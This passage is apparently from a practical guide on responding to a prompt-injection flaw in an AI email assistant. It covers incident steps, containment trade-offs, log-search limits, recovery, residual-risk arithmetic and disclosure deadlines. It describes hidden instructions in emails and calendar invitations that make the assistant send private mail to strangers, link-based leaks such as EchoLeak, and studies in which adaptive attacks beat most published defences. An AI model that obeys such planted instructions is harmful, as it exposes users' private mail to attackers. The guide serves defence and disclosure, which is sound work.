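1. Within one hour, the person on call reads the report and stops the automatic deletion of logs. That person may switch off a feature immediately.
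2. Within four hours, staff make a first search of the logs. If there is probably an incident, the person on call declares one without asking for approval.
3. An incident lead then takes charge of the investigation and containment. Engineers carry out the technical work, and a lawyer checks which authorities the company has to inform. The incident record includes the report's reference number, so that staff can find one from the other.
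4. Within 24 hours of the report, the person who has been dealing with the finder gives an update.
5. Every day, the lead reviews what the company is withholding, from whom and why.
6. Before closing the incident, the lead records whether anyone else has the same flaw. The vulnerability case stays open until the company has finished with the flaw itself.

The first step is to stop deleting logs, because lost records cannot be replaced. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, an early proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people should preserve the evidence before their preferred explanation becomes the official account. For example, an email company that has already decided its product is safe may not search thoroughly for victims.

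Declaring an incident should be easier than canceling one. Anyone on call should be able to declare an incident, but only the incident lead should be able to call it a false alarm, and they should have to write down why. Otherwise a tired engineer can dismiss a report at midnight and nobody will look at it again.

CoSAI's table of roles makes an "incident commander" accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, with engineers doing the work. The table also requires consulting lawyers before a model goes offline. Consulting them first is reasonable for a whole product, but too slow for a single feature that is leaking mail. The email company's lead should have written authority to switch off any feature and tell the lawyer afterwards. A director could decide whether to shut down the whole service, provided someone can always reach one.

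CoSAI's table makes the legal team accountable for external communications and the press office responsible for carrying them out, but it doesn't mention the researcher who filed the report. If every message to the researcher has to go through a lawyer, the researcher may hear nothing for a week and reasonably conclude that the company is ignoring the report. The same contact should therefore stay in touch throughout, using wording the lawyer has approved in advance. The contact doesn't need access to the whole investigation.

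The contact should tell the finder whether the company has confirmed the flaw, whether a temporary protection is in place and when the next update will come. If there are signs that someone else has used the attack, the contact should say so in general terms, because this affects how carefully the finder must guard the details. The company should withhold the names of affected customers, the contents of their mail, any clues about the attacker and the exact patterns staff are searching for, since an attacker who learned those patterns could avoid them.

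Investigators need to know which accounts and addresses the researcher used, so that they can separate the researcher's tests from real attacks. They should also ask the researcher whether other versions of the message worked, since an attacker may have used one of those.

### What turns an incident into a disclosure

Suppose the email company learns of the problem from a customer rather than a researcher. The customer complains that a stranger has quoted from their private mail. Staff trace the leak to instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, which the assistant followed. They can stop the leak by disconnecting the calendar, but the calendar service passes the same text to other companies' assistants, and the supplier's model may follow the instructions there too.

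An incident should lead to a disclosure whenever someone outside the company has the same flaw or needs to act on it. In this example, that means the supplier, the maker of the calendar service and possibly other makers of email assistants, as well as the company's own customers if they have to change a setting or check their sent mail. Staff should open a vulnerability case as they would for a report from outside, with its own reference number and a named person in charge. Otherwise, the company is likely to forget the flaw once the leak stops.

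The report to the supplier should contain the shortest input that still triggers the flaw, the number of successes and attempts, the model version, and whether attackers are using the flaw, but not customers' mail. CoSAI expects AI incident reporting to require both removing personal data and disclosing vulnerabilities to AI providers. The simplest way to do both is to repeat the attack in a mailbox of invented messages and send the supplier the records of that test.

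The company should send this report within 24 hours of reproducing the attack. If attackers are active, it should contact the supplier immediately, even if the diagnosis is incomplete. A supplier that sees traffic from many customers may be able to spot the same attack elsewhere, and Nelson and colleagues note that service providers can sometimes use what they learn from one customer's incident to protect others. A lawyer may prefer to wait until the investigation ends, because an early account could be wrong and might be used against the company later. The company can reduce this risk by marking the report as preliminary and separating what it has observed from what it suspects.

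Both firms should agree on these exchanges before anything goes wrong. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts with suppliers cover the disclosure of vulnerabilities, threats and incidents. They suggest a contract may also limit what a provider can tell other customers. For example, the email company might let its supplier share the technique but not the company's name.

Nelson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of communication about an incident: coordinating the response, formally notifying the people affected, making public statements, and sharing information about threats. Each needs a different level of detail. The supplier needs the full crafted message, while a competitor may only need to know that calendar invitations can carry hidden instructions. A customer who has lost mail needs to know which messages left and when. Companies can also share threat information with governments,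 and CISA published a playbook in January 2025 for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### Containment measures and their costs

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading before anyone has a permanent fix. CoSAI's suggestions depend on how the system works. Staff can quarantine a suspicious source if a model answers questions from a collection of documents, erase the memory of an assistant that has one, or disable an agent's tools. CoSAI tells companies to consider the effect on the business but says little about the drawbacks of each measure. The table below gives the main options for the email assistant.

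| Measure | What it achieves | Cost and remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off sending | Stops the assistant from mailing anything to an outsider | Customers' automatic replies stop. Data may still leave through a calendar invitation or a web link |
| Ask the customer before sending | Keeps the feature while blocking silent leaks | More clicks, and busy customers may approve without reading |
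| Revoke access tokens, the digital keys that let the assistant into a mailbox or calendar | Cuts off the assistant, and anyone who has stolen a key | Customers have to reconnect their accounts. The company may lose access to evidence |
| Filter incoming text | Blocks the known message within minutes | A reworded message may get through, and some honest mail will not |
| Ignore mail from unknown senders | Blocks most strangers' instructions | No summaries for new contacts, and an attacker can use a known contact's hacked account |
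| Erase the assistant's memory | Removes malicious instructions that it has stored | Customers lose their saved preferences, and investigators lose evidence unless they copy it first |
| Withdraw a model version | May remove a weakness that arrived with an update | The older version may be just as weak, behave differently or no longer be available |
| Take the assistant offline | Stops every attack that goes through it | Customers lose the whole product |

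For the crafted message, the best first step is to switch off sending. This works however the message is worded, takes minutes and leaves the summaries running. Withdrawing the model version is a poor emergency measure because the company should test the older version first, and it doesn't have time for that during an attack. Sotiropoulos recommends testing that a chatbot's protections still work after a switch to a new major version of the model, and the same precaution makes sense when going back to an old one.

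CoSAI also suggests lowering a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are. This is unlikely to help much here, because a lower temperature makes the model choose its most likely response more often. For a message that already works 60% of the time, that response may be to obey.

Staff may have to choose between preserving evidence and acting quickly. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, but while mail is leaking, another customer's mailbox could be exposed during an hour spent copying files. The company can avoid most of this conflict by switching off sending first, which destroys no evidence. Staff should then copy the relevant records before erasing the memory, revoking tokens or changing the model, since each of these may destroy evidence or make it harder to obtain.

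Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding how long each measure should last. An emergency workaround might have to be removed within hours and a temporary one within two weeks, while a permanent one can stay. The email company should record an end date for every measure. Without one, a crude filter may keep blocking legitimate mail for months because nobody remembers why it is there.

### The email assistant, hour by hour

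The researcher's report arrives at 09:00 on 4 November. The flaw has been live for 75 days, since 21 August, when the company first let the assistant send mail without asking. The company keeps its logs for 30 days, so they go back only to 5 October.

By 10:00 the person on call has read the report, stopped the deletion of logs and asked the researcher which accounts the tests involved. By 11:00 staff have found the researcher's 40 test messages in the logs, which is enough to show that the attack works. They will measure its success rate later. At 11:30 the person on call switches off sending for every customer, and a notice in the app explains the change. Sotiropoulos recommends such a notice when a company disables emailing after a prompt injection attack.

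Engineers then repeat the attack to check that nothing leaves the test mailbox. Meanwhile, other staff search the logs for mail that the assistant sent without confirmation, soon after reading a new message, to an address the customer had never written to. By 13:00 they have a first result, and the company's next steps depend on it.

| Hours since the report | No signs of exploitation | Signs of exploitation |
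|---|---|---|
| 4 | The search finds only the researcher's tests. The case remains a vulnerability, and sending stays off | Three customers' assistants sent 1,900 messages to one unknown address between 7 October and 2 November. The person on call declares an incident |
| 5 | Engineers try other wordings and other routes, such as calendar invitations | Staff copy the logs, settings and hidden instructions, then revoke the assistant's access to the three mailboxes. The lawyer starts checking legal deadlines |
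| 6 | The contact tells the researcher that sending is off and that staff are still searching | The contact tells the researcher the same. The incident lead asks the supplier to preserve its own records and look for similar attacks |
| 12 | A slower search for small or irregular leaks runs overnight | The same search finds two more victims, whose mail went to a different address |
| 24 | The company sends the supplier a demonstration made with invented mail. The researcher hears that the logs show no misuse since 5 October | The company phones the five customers and tells them what left their mailboxes. The researcher hears that someone else has used the flaw |
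| 36 | Engineers test a version that asks before sending | Staff find that some of the hidden instructions arrived in calendar invitations, and report this to the calendar service |
| 48 | Sending returns, with confirmation for every message | Sending stays off while staff look for other routes that the attacker may have used |
| 72 | The lead reviews what the company still doesn't know, above all about the 45 days without logs | The lead does the same, and the recovery plan takes over more of the work |

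The first four hours are the same in both versions. The company switches off sending before it knows whether there are any victims, because the attack takes little effort, a wrong guess could be very harmful, and the attacker might leave no evidence.

In the second version, Nelson and colleagues' guidance would allow the lead to consider letting the attack continue in a controlled environment to learn more about the attacker. They advise discussing this with the legal department first and warn that the delay can be dangerous. The email company already has the attacker's messages and addresses, so it would gain little by waiting, and it should not use a real customer's mailbox as bait.

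The second search is worth the extra night's work. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can lead responders to underestimate an incident and let it continue against other targets. Searching only for the first unknown address would have missed two customers.

Staff might also suspect the researcher, who knew about the flaw and had sent test messages to a second address. The attacks began almost a month before the tests, which makes the researcher a less likely suspect but doesn't prove innocence. A good report isn't evidence of guilt, so the company should keep to its safe harbour unless it finds real evidence that the researcher broke the rules.

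### The limits of log searches

A clean search in the first version covers 30 of the 75 days (40%) on which an attacker could have used the flaw. Suppose staff had put the chance of a single attack at 10%, with each of the 75 days equally likely. Even if the search would detect every attack in the logs, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 6%.

The search is better evidence about large campaigns. If ten attacks had occurred on independently chosen days, the chance that all fell in the period without logs would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The email company can therefore be fairly confident that nobody attacked its customers steadily throughout the 75 days. It has much weaker grounds for ruling out one careful attack in September, or a short campaign that ended before October.

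Searches can also miss attacks within the period they cover. If the method detects only 80% of attacks, the clean search effectively covers 32% of the exposure. If the company had let deletion continue for the ten working days it allows for accepting a report, only 16 of the original 75 days, or 21%, would have remained.

In the second version, the earliest trace of an attack is from 7 October, two days after the logs begin. The attacks could have started that day by coincidence, but they more likely began earlier and the company has deleted the evidence. The company should tell customers that it doesn't know the start date, and should not count only the mail it can see.

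In the first version, an honest company would say that it searched its records from 5 October onward and found no misuse, and that it has no records for the 45 days before that. "We have no evidence that anyone was affected" would be true but misleading, since most readers would assume the company had been able to check.

### How privacy promises restrict the search

CoSAI and Sotiropoulos disagree about how much to log. CoSAI recommends recording the input and output of every interaction, with privacy controls. Sotiropoulos advises a chatbot company to avoid logging full prompts and responses unless it anonymises them or needs them for troubleshooting, and to keep other details, such as times and session numbers, for a year. Sotiropoulos's approach is the better default for the email assistant, because its prompts contain customers' private mail, and a complete log would be a second copy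 of their mailboxes that would attract attackers.

The company can still investigate most leaks if it records what the assistant does. A list of times, sessions, tools and recipients would show, without staff needing the text of any message, that the assistant read a new message and then sent 40 messages to an unfamiliar address. If the company had kept this list for a year, it could have searched all 75 days. The list would reduce privacy by recording who writes to whom, and it would not reveal an attack that only changed the wording of a summary. But keeping the list for a year and carefully protected text for 30 days would have been far more useful than keeping everything for 30 days.

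Promises about access can restrict an investigation as much as promises about storage. If the company has told customers that its staff never read their mail, investigators cannot simply open a mailbox to check whether a suspicious message was genuine. They could ask the customer for permission, or run a program that looks for the crafted message and reports only whether it is there. Such a scan might still break the promise, depending on the exact wording, so the company should settle this with its lawyer before an incident.

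Customers can check their own sent mail, which may still include messages from August and September unless the attacker made the assistant delete them. This is probably the best evidence left for the period without logs, but the company can't ask for it without revealing that something was wrong.

A promise to delete logs after 30 days conflicts with the first step of the handover, which is to stop deleting them. The company should state in advance, in its privacy notice, that it may keep relevant records longer during a security investigation. The exception should cover only the records investigators need, and the incident lead should set a date for deleting them.

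The supplier may have few records to offer. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a chatbot company switches to a model provider whose contract limits the logging of customer data. This is good for customers' privacy, but the provider may be unable to help reconstruct an attack. The email company should find out what its supplier keeps, and for how long, before relying on that supplier in its incident plan.

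### Common failures and how to recognise them

Many companies have separate addresses for safety and security reports, and sometimes separate teams. A customer might tell the safety team that the assistant "went mad" and wrote to strangers, while a researcher sends the security team the crafted message that caused it, so each team has half the evidence. This failure shows up when a later review finds related but unlinked reports in both inboxes, days or weeks apart. A shared queue prevents it only if the same people also see complaints to customer support, since victims are more likely to write there than to either team.

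Another failure is to close a report as "expected behaviour" while an attack is under way. This is a particular risk with AI because staff know that models sometimes follow hidden instructions, so they may see the report as nothing new and close it without checking whether anyone is exploiting the behaviour. Two warning signs are closed reports with no record of a log search and several finders reporting the same behaviour in a short time. The email company should not let staff close any report of leaked data until they have recorded which dates they searched in the logs and what they found.

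An operator may also never hear from the developer. If the developer learns of an attack on its model and improves a filter without telling the companies that build on it, the email company may find out from the press or from a customer who has lost mail. A subtler sign is a sudden drop in an attack's success rate when the email company has changed nothing. Staff should ask the developer what happened, because it may have already known about the weakness, and attackers may have been using it before the change.

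The UK code requires developers to notify operators of security updates, and Sotiropoulos suggests that a language model provider do this by email. An email to whoever opened the account years ago is not much use in an emergency, so the contract should name an address that reaches the person on call. The email company should test that address at least once a year.

The opposite failure happens after an incident, when a company stops the leak, helps its customers and tells nobody else about the flaw. It is easy to find in the records because there is an incident report but no vulnerability case. The people who handled the incident may be exhausted and have other work, so the lead has to assign the case to someone before closing the incident.

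Exercises can reveal most of these problems in advance. CoSAI recommends discussing an imagined attack every quarter and suggests practical drills. The email company could send itself a fake report on a Friday evening, with a hint that a customer has already lost mail. It should measure how long the report takes to reach someone who can switch off sending, and how long the supplier then takes to answer.

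## Recovering when the flaw cannot be fully fixed

The email company has switched off the assistant's ability to send email and must decide how to bring it back. After an attack on ordinary software, engineers install a patch or restore a clean backup. Both may fail here because the crafted message exploits a general weakness of language models, which older models may share. The recovery plan has to explain how to rebuild the assistant and how to run it safely if the weakness remains.

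### What the plan has to restore

An AI product has several parts that change at different times. If engineers bring back last month's model but keep this month's instructions, they create a combination that nobody has tested. The plan should list every part and the records that staff need to restore it.

| Part | What staff need | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | A saved copy or, for a hosted model, the exact version name | The email company has no copy of its supplier's model |
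| Training data, such as the spam filter's examples | Dated copies that show where each item came from | Every copy may contain the poisoned items |
| System prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) and settings | Every earlier version, with a log of changes | Someone made an urgent change by hand and did not log it |
| Retrieval index, which lets the assistant search a customer's mail | The original mailbox, to rebuild the index from | The malicious message is still in the mailbox |
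| Agent memory, what the assistant has stored about each customer | Dated copies | A recent copy may contain the attacker's instructions |
| Tool permissions | An approved list, stored away from the running system | An old copy may bring back the permission that caused the harm |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens | New ones | An attacker may still hold the old ones |

Sotiropoulos advises a chatbot company to back up its prompts, retrieval data, settings and details of how it accesses its model provider. He doesn't mention agent memory or tool permissions by name, but both matter a great deal for an assistant that can take actions.

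Version control software keeps every earlier version of a file and records who changed it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they give to others, and recommends a log of changes to system prompts. A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not that it was safe to begin with. Customers can't check the hash of a hosted model because they never receive the file. The email company could instead run the same harmless tasks every day and investigate if the results suddenly change.

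A state is "known good" only if somebody has tested it. The version that ran just before the incident doesn't qualify, because the flaw had been live for 75 days. For each state it trusts, the company should record the date, the version of every part and the tests it passed.

The order of the work matters too. If attackers have used the flaw, the company should restore each victim's account as follows:

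1. Find the malicious messages and calendar invitations and move them where the assistant cannot read them.
2. Erase what the assistant has stored since 21 August, when the flaw went live, because the logs do not show when the attacks began.
3. Rebuild the retrieval index from the cleaned mailbox.
4. Restore the approved prompt and permissions.
5. Let the customer reconnect the account, which creates new access tokens.

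If the customer reconnects first, the assistant may read the same message and start leaking mail again.

### When going back does not help

The older version may have the same flaw. The model that the email company used in early August would probably have followed the crafted message too, but at that time the assistant had to ask before sending anything. The company can therefore return to a known good state by restoring the old permissions, without changing the model.

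An older model may even be easier to attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a coding test in which a filter for cyber content sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Hidden instructions succeeded in 57% of attempts, and every success came through the older model. Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests it answered itself. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the filter chose which requests each model received, and the two did about equally well on another benchmark. But Gray Swan, the security firm that built the attacking software, trains it against earlier Claude models, and real attackers have also had more time to practise on old models.

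Restoring a backup doesn't help if an attacker poisoned the data before the backup was made. Suppose the email company keeps 30 days of backups for its spam filter, and an attacker began marking malicious messages as "not spam" 60 days ago. Every backup contains false labels. ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all, and requires them to document where public training data came from. The company should likewise record which customer account supplied each label. It could then retrain the filter without the labels from the attacker's accounts. It should also keep one backup a month for a year, since recent backups alone cannot undo a slow attack.

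Sometimes the old version no longer exists. A customer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification needed*, quotes a notice that four GPT-5 versions will shut down on 10 December 2026. The customer could not tell whether the general name "gpt-5-mini" would also stop working or only the dated version. A recovery plan should give the dated name, because a general name may later point to a different model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model and requests to that model fail. Databricks, a data platform that also hosts models, may temporarily redirect requests to a similar version if a partner gives too little notice. This prevents an outage, but customers may then be running a model they have never tested.

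A model can also become unavailable without notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 and disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers the same day. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 19 days. The email company therefore needs a second model that it has already tested, or a version of its product that works without a model.

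### A software patch compared with the options for AI

No option for addressing a flaw in a model is as conclusive as a software patch. The times below are rough estimates for a small company.

| Option | Time | Cost and side effects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch, for comparison | Days to weeks | Testing and installation | Usually nothing |
| Filtering | Hours to days | Delays, and some honest mail blocked | Reworded attacks |
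| Narrower permissions | Minutes to days | Extra clicks or lost features | Misleading summaries, and any way out that staff overlooked |
| Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of attacks | Weeks | Specialist work, and the model may get worse at other tasks | Attacks unlike the examples |
| Retraining | Months | Very expensive, and only the supplier can do it | Unknown weaknesses in the new model |
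| Withdrawal | Minutes | Customers lose the feature or product | Harm already done, and the flaw itself if the feature returns unchanged |

Suppliers often apply a quick fix first and leave the deeper repair for later. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it largely dealt with some child safety problems by changing the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai, and planned to address them in training for future models. A company that uses the model through an API writes its own system prompt, so it would not automatically get that improvement. The email company should ask its supplier whether a fix is in the model or only in the supplier's own app.

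Fine-tuning is becoming harder to buy. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that have not recently used a fine-tuned model have been unable to start new fine-tuning jobs since 2 July 2026. Active customers will lose that option on 6 January 2027. A company that depends on OpenAI should not plan on fine-tuning as a repair.

### How long the defences last

Most defences work well against attacks their designers already know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees what fails and changes the message. The attacks came from automated methods and a contest with more than 500 people. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

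- Extra instructions. One defence marks which text the model should trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, adaptive ones more than 95%.
- Fine-tuning. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- Filters. Adaptive attacks beat three of four detection models more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time.

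Many of the successful messages looked like routine office instructions. One told the assistant that company policy required it to delete a tracking file whenever it moved a meeting. A filter that blocked every message like this would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. On one small open model, the strongest known attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across the defences, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. The figures depend on the model and how hard the attacker tries, but both studies suggest that a company should not rely on tests that use old attacks.

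Controls outside the model have lasted better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker tried to extract secrets from systems with nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, code can look for a known password much more easily than it can recognise private mail.

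Newer products have also improved. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, quotes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the company's newer models in "auto mode", which checks the text coming in and the actions going out. This is good evidence of progress, but if the true success rate were 0.4% per attempt, a test of this size would still record no successes about one time in 18. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

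### The arithmetic of remaining risk

Suppose the email company adds a filter that cuts the crafted message's success rate from 60% to 2%. If p is the chance of success per attempt and n is the number of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | over 99% | almost 100% |
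| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An attacker who can send 100 messages to one customer therefore still has about an 87% chance of success. To bring that below 5%, the company would need to cut the success rate per message to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The filter still helps against a mass attack. If an attacker sends one message to each of 10,000 customers, the expected number of leaked mailboxes falls from 6,000 to 200.

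Real attempts are not fully independent. A filter that blocks a message once will probably block an identical copy, and some situations are much easier to attack than others. The table compares the formula with results from three tests of Anthropic's models. The first comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat, and the third from Anthropic's system card.

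| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, general benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with added safeguards | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% (18 of 40 scenarios) |

In the third test, every attempt failed in 22 scenarios, and the other 18 had an average success rate of about 4.6%. The email company should likewise report results separately for mail, attachments and calendar invitations, because the average can be low even when one route is weak.

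The formula can also understate the risk, because it doesn't account for attackers improving. When Gray Swan trained its attacking software for longer and on more varied attacks, the software's success rate against Opus 5 without added safeguards rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life, because the software had practised on the same scenarios it was tested on. That is less reassuring for the email company, because anyone can open an account and practise on its assistant.

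### Limiting what a successful attack can reach

The damage depends on how often attacks succeed and how much data each successful attack can reach. Suppose each of the 10,000 customers has 20,000 messages, about 200 of them from the past week. The table shows the expected number of messages exposed if an attacker attacks each customer once.

| What the assistant can read | 60% success | 2% success |
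|---|---|---|
| The whole mailbox | 120 million | 4 million |
| The past week's mail | 1.2 million | 40,000 |

On its own, limiting the assistant to a week's mail works better here than a filter alone, and rewording the message doesn't weaken the limit. However, customers could no longer ask about older mail. The number of messages is only a rough measure of harm, because one recent password reset may be more useful to an attacker than years of newsletters.

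Willison argues that data theft becomes possible whenever a system combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. An email assistant has to read private mail, and much of that mail comes from strangers, so the company can most easily control how data gets out. Data can also leave without an email being sent. According to Willison, EchoLeak took data out in the address of a web link, and Microsoft's filters for prompt injection did not stop it.

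The company should therefore require the customer's approval for every message or invitation to an outsider, and remove external links and images from summaries. Ordinary program code has to enforce these rules, because a model that follows an attacker's instructions may ignore the same rules in its system prompt. The code should also write the approval request, showing the real recipient and what will leave the mailbox. If the model wrote the request, the attacker could make a theft look like a routine reply.

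These limits still leave the risk of a false summary. An attacker could change a supplier's bank details in the summary of a genuine invoice, and the customer might then pay the wrong person. The assistant could show payment details directly from the original message, with a link to it.

### Deciding that a case is closed

The company should record a case as "fixed" only if the flaw has gone. If the model still sometimes follows hidden instructions but can't send anything out, "mitigated" is more accurate. Before closing the researcher's case under either label, staff should complete the following tests on accounts with invented mail:

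- Original message. They run it 300 times in separate conversations, and nothing leaves the mailbox. They also record how often the model tried to send something.
- Variants. They try other languages, attachments, calendar invitations and instructions disguised as office policy. Someone who knows how the defence works then spends at least two days trying to break it.
- Worst case. They replace the model with a short program that always tries to send out the whole mailbox. If anything gets through without approval, the permissions have failed.
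- Normal use. They check that the assistant can still summarise and answer honest mail.

The worst-case test is especially valuable because its result doesn't depend on chance or on how persuasive the attacker is. For the variants, the company should not rely on automated attacks alone. In one part of Nasr and colleagues' study, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The researcher who reported the flaw may also be willing to try again.

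A test result applies only to the version tested, so the company should repeat the tests whenever the model, system prompt, tools or permissions change, and add a few new attacks each time. ETSI recommends that developers test a major update like a new model and help operators prepare for it, for example with early access. It also requires operators to tell users before updating a model. If the supplier can change its model without warning, the email company should run a shorter version of the tests every week.

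Someone other than the engineer who built the defence should approve the closure and sign a statement of the remaining risk. ETSI recommends that warnings about unresolved threats describe the risk, its possible effects and what people should do. Business customers that run the assistant for their staff need the test results, the version and the settings that keep it safe. Ordinary users need something much shorter, such as:

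> Hidden text in an email or invitation can still mislead the assistant. The assistant cannot send anything to an outsider without your approval, but its summaries may be wrong, so it is safer to check payment details in the original message before you pay.

The supplier should give the email company a similar warning about its model. The email company should reopen the case if any test fails, if a customer reports a similar leak, or if the company wants to let the assistant send mail without approval again.

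### A recovery exercise

For testing a recovery plan, Sotiropoulos refers companies to a tabletop exercise on AI that CISA ran with industry. Talking through an imagined attack helps people agree on who decides what, but it can't show whether a backup works. The email company should therefore also rebuild a copy of its assistant once a year, using invented mailboxes.

The organiser secretly makes three changes to the copy. The first puts a malicious instruction into the assistant's memory 45 days before the exercise. The second removes the approval step from the settings ten days before the exercise. The third blocks the supplier's current model, as if the supplier had withdrawn it that morning. The recovery team has four hours to restore a safe service, and knows only that a customer has complained about strange messages.

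The team fails if any of these things happens:

- It cannot tell which model, prompt and permissions were in use on a given day.
- It restores a backup that still contains the malicious instruction.
- The restored assistant can send mail without approval.
- An old access token still works.
- The backup model fails the closure tests, or nobody has tested it.
- Only one person has a password or knows a step that the recovery depends on.
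- The team declares the service safe without running the tests.
- Four hours pass and customers have neither a safe assistant nor a basic mailbox that works without one.

The recovery plan can work even if the service returns with fewer features. For example, it has worked if the team can offer only a plain mailbox after four hours but can show that the mailbox is safe. The company should assign each failure in the exercise to someone, set a date for correcting it, and repeat that part.

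## When to publish and whom to tell first

After the email company closes the researcher's case as "mitigated", the supplier's model may still follow hidden instructions in other companies' products. The researcher wants to publish, and the company has to decide whom to tell about the flaw, in what order and how soon.

### The 90-day bargain

Software vendors and finders usually settle these questions with a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, made 90 days the common standard. The vendor has that long to prepare a fix in private, and then the finder publishes whether or not the fix is ready. Without a deadline, the vendor would have little reason to hurry.

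Google Project Zero (2019) set deadlines out of concern that patches were taking too long to reach users. Of 1,927 issues counted since February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a patch. Vendors can meet a firm deadline, but these figures don't show how many would have been as quick without one.

Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install it. For example, if the patch came out on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77.

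### Why the deadlines are shrinking

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security researcher Himanshu Anand's argument that the 90-day window rested on four assumptions: nobody else has found the flaw, anyone who does will take their time, the vendor has a head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack. Anand gives examples against all four. When Anand reported a flaw in an online shop, ten other people had already reported it in the previous six weeks. With help from a language model, Anand turned patches for the web framework React into a working attack in 30 minutes. Linux distributors had agreed a five-day embargo on a flaw called Dirty Frag, but it lasted only hours because other people had found and published the same kind of flaw.

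Anand picked these cases to make a point, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that different finders are discovering the same vulnerability more often. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP that a public demonstration of an attack used to take a month or two and now takes hours or days. He added, in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), that attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities and that this share shows no sign of rising.

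A simple model shows how much a shorter deadline can achieve. If other people find the same flaw at random, on average once every m days, the chance that at least one of them finds it within t days is:

1 − e^(−t/m)

| Average time to rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| One month | 63% | 86% | 95% |

If it takes a year on average for someone else to rediscover a flaw, a flaw kept secret for 90 days will usually not be rediscovered in that time. If it takes a month, the flaw will be rediscovered within even 30 days more often than not, and most of the benefit of a short deadline has to come from vendors fixing the flaw sooner.

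### The new terms

Project Zero changed its rules on 13 November 2026, and Anthropic announced a change to its own three days later. The table draws on these announcements, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, and Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

| | Anthropic | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
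| Deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for all others | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| Start | Reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Earlier ones keep the 90-day deadline | Already in force |
| If a patch comes early | Full technical details 30 days after the patch (previously 45) | Details on the deadline, with no extra time |
| Extra time | 14 days on request if the vendor is making progress, and more for exceptionally complex repairs | No grace period, and rare exceptions for hardware |
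| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | A separate Google policy applies |
| No reply from the vendor | An outside coordinator after 15 days (previously 30) | The deadline stands |

Suppose a vendor releases a patch on day 29. Anthropic would generally hold back the full details until day 59. From 2028 Project Zero will publish them on day 30, which leaves users one day to update. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that Project Zero is dropping the extra month because attackers can work out the details from a patch almost immediately. That is probably true of skilled attackers. Anthropic's extra month still helps against people who wouldn't analyse a patch but would copy a published attack.

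The two also disagree about whether severity should affect deadlines. Project Zero ignores it because attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a mild one. That reasoning is sound for discovery, but harm also depends on what attackers can do with the flaw, so Anthropic has a reason to move faster on the worst ones. However, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view when they disagree about severity, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a flaw "medium" instead of "high".

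### Objections from the people who have to fix the flaws

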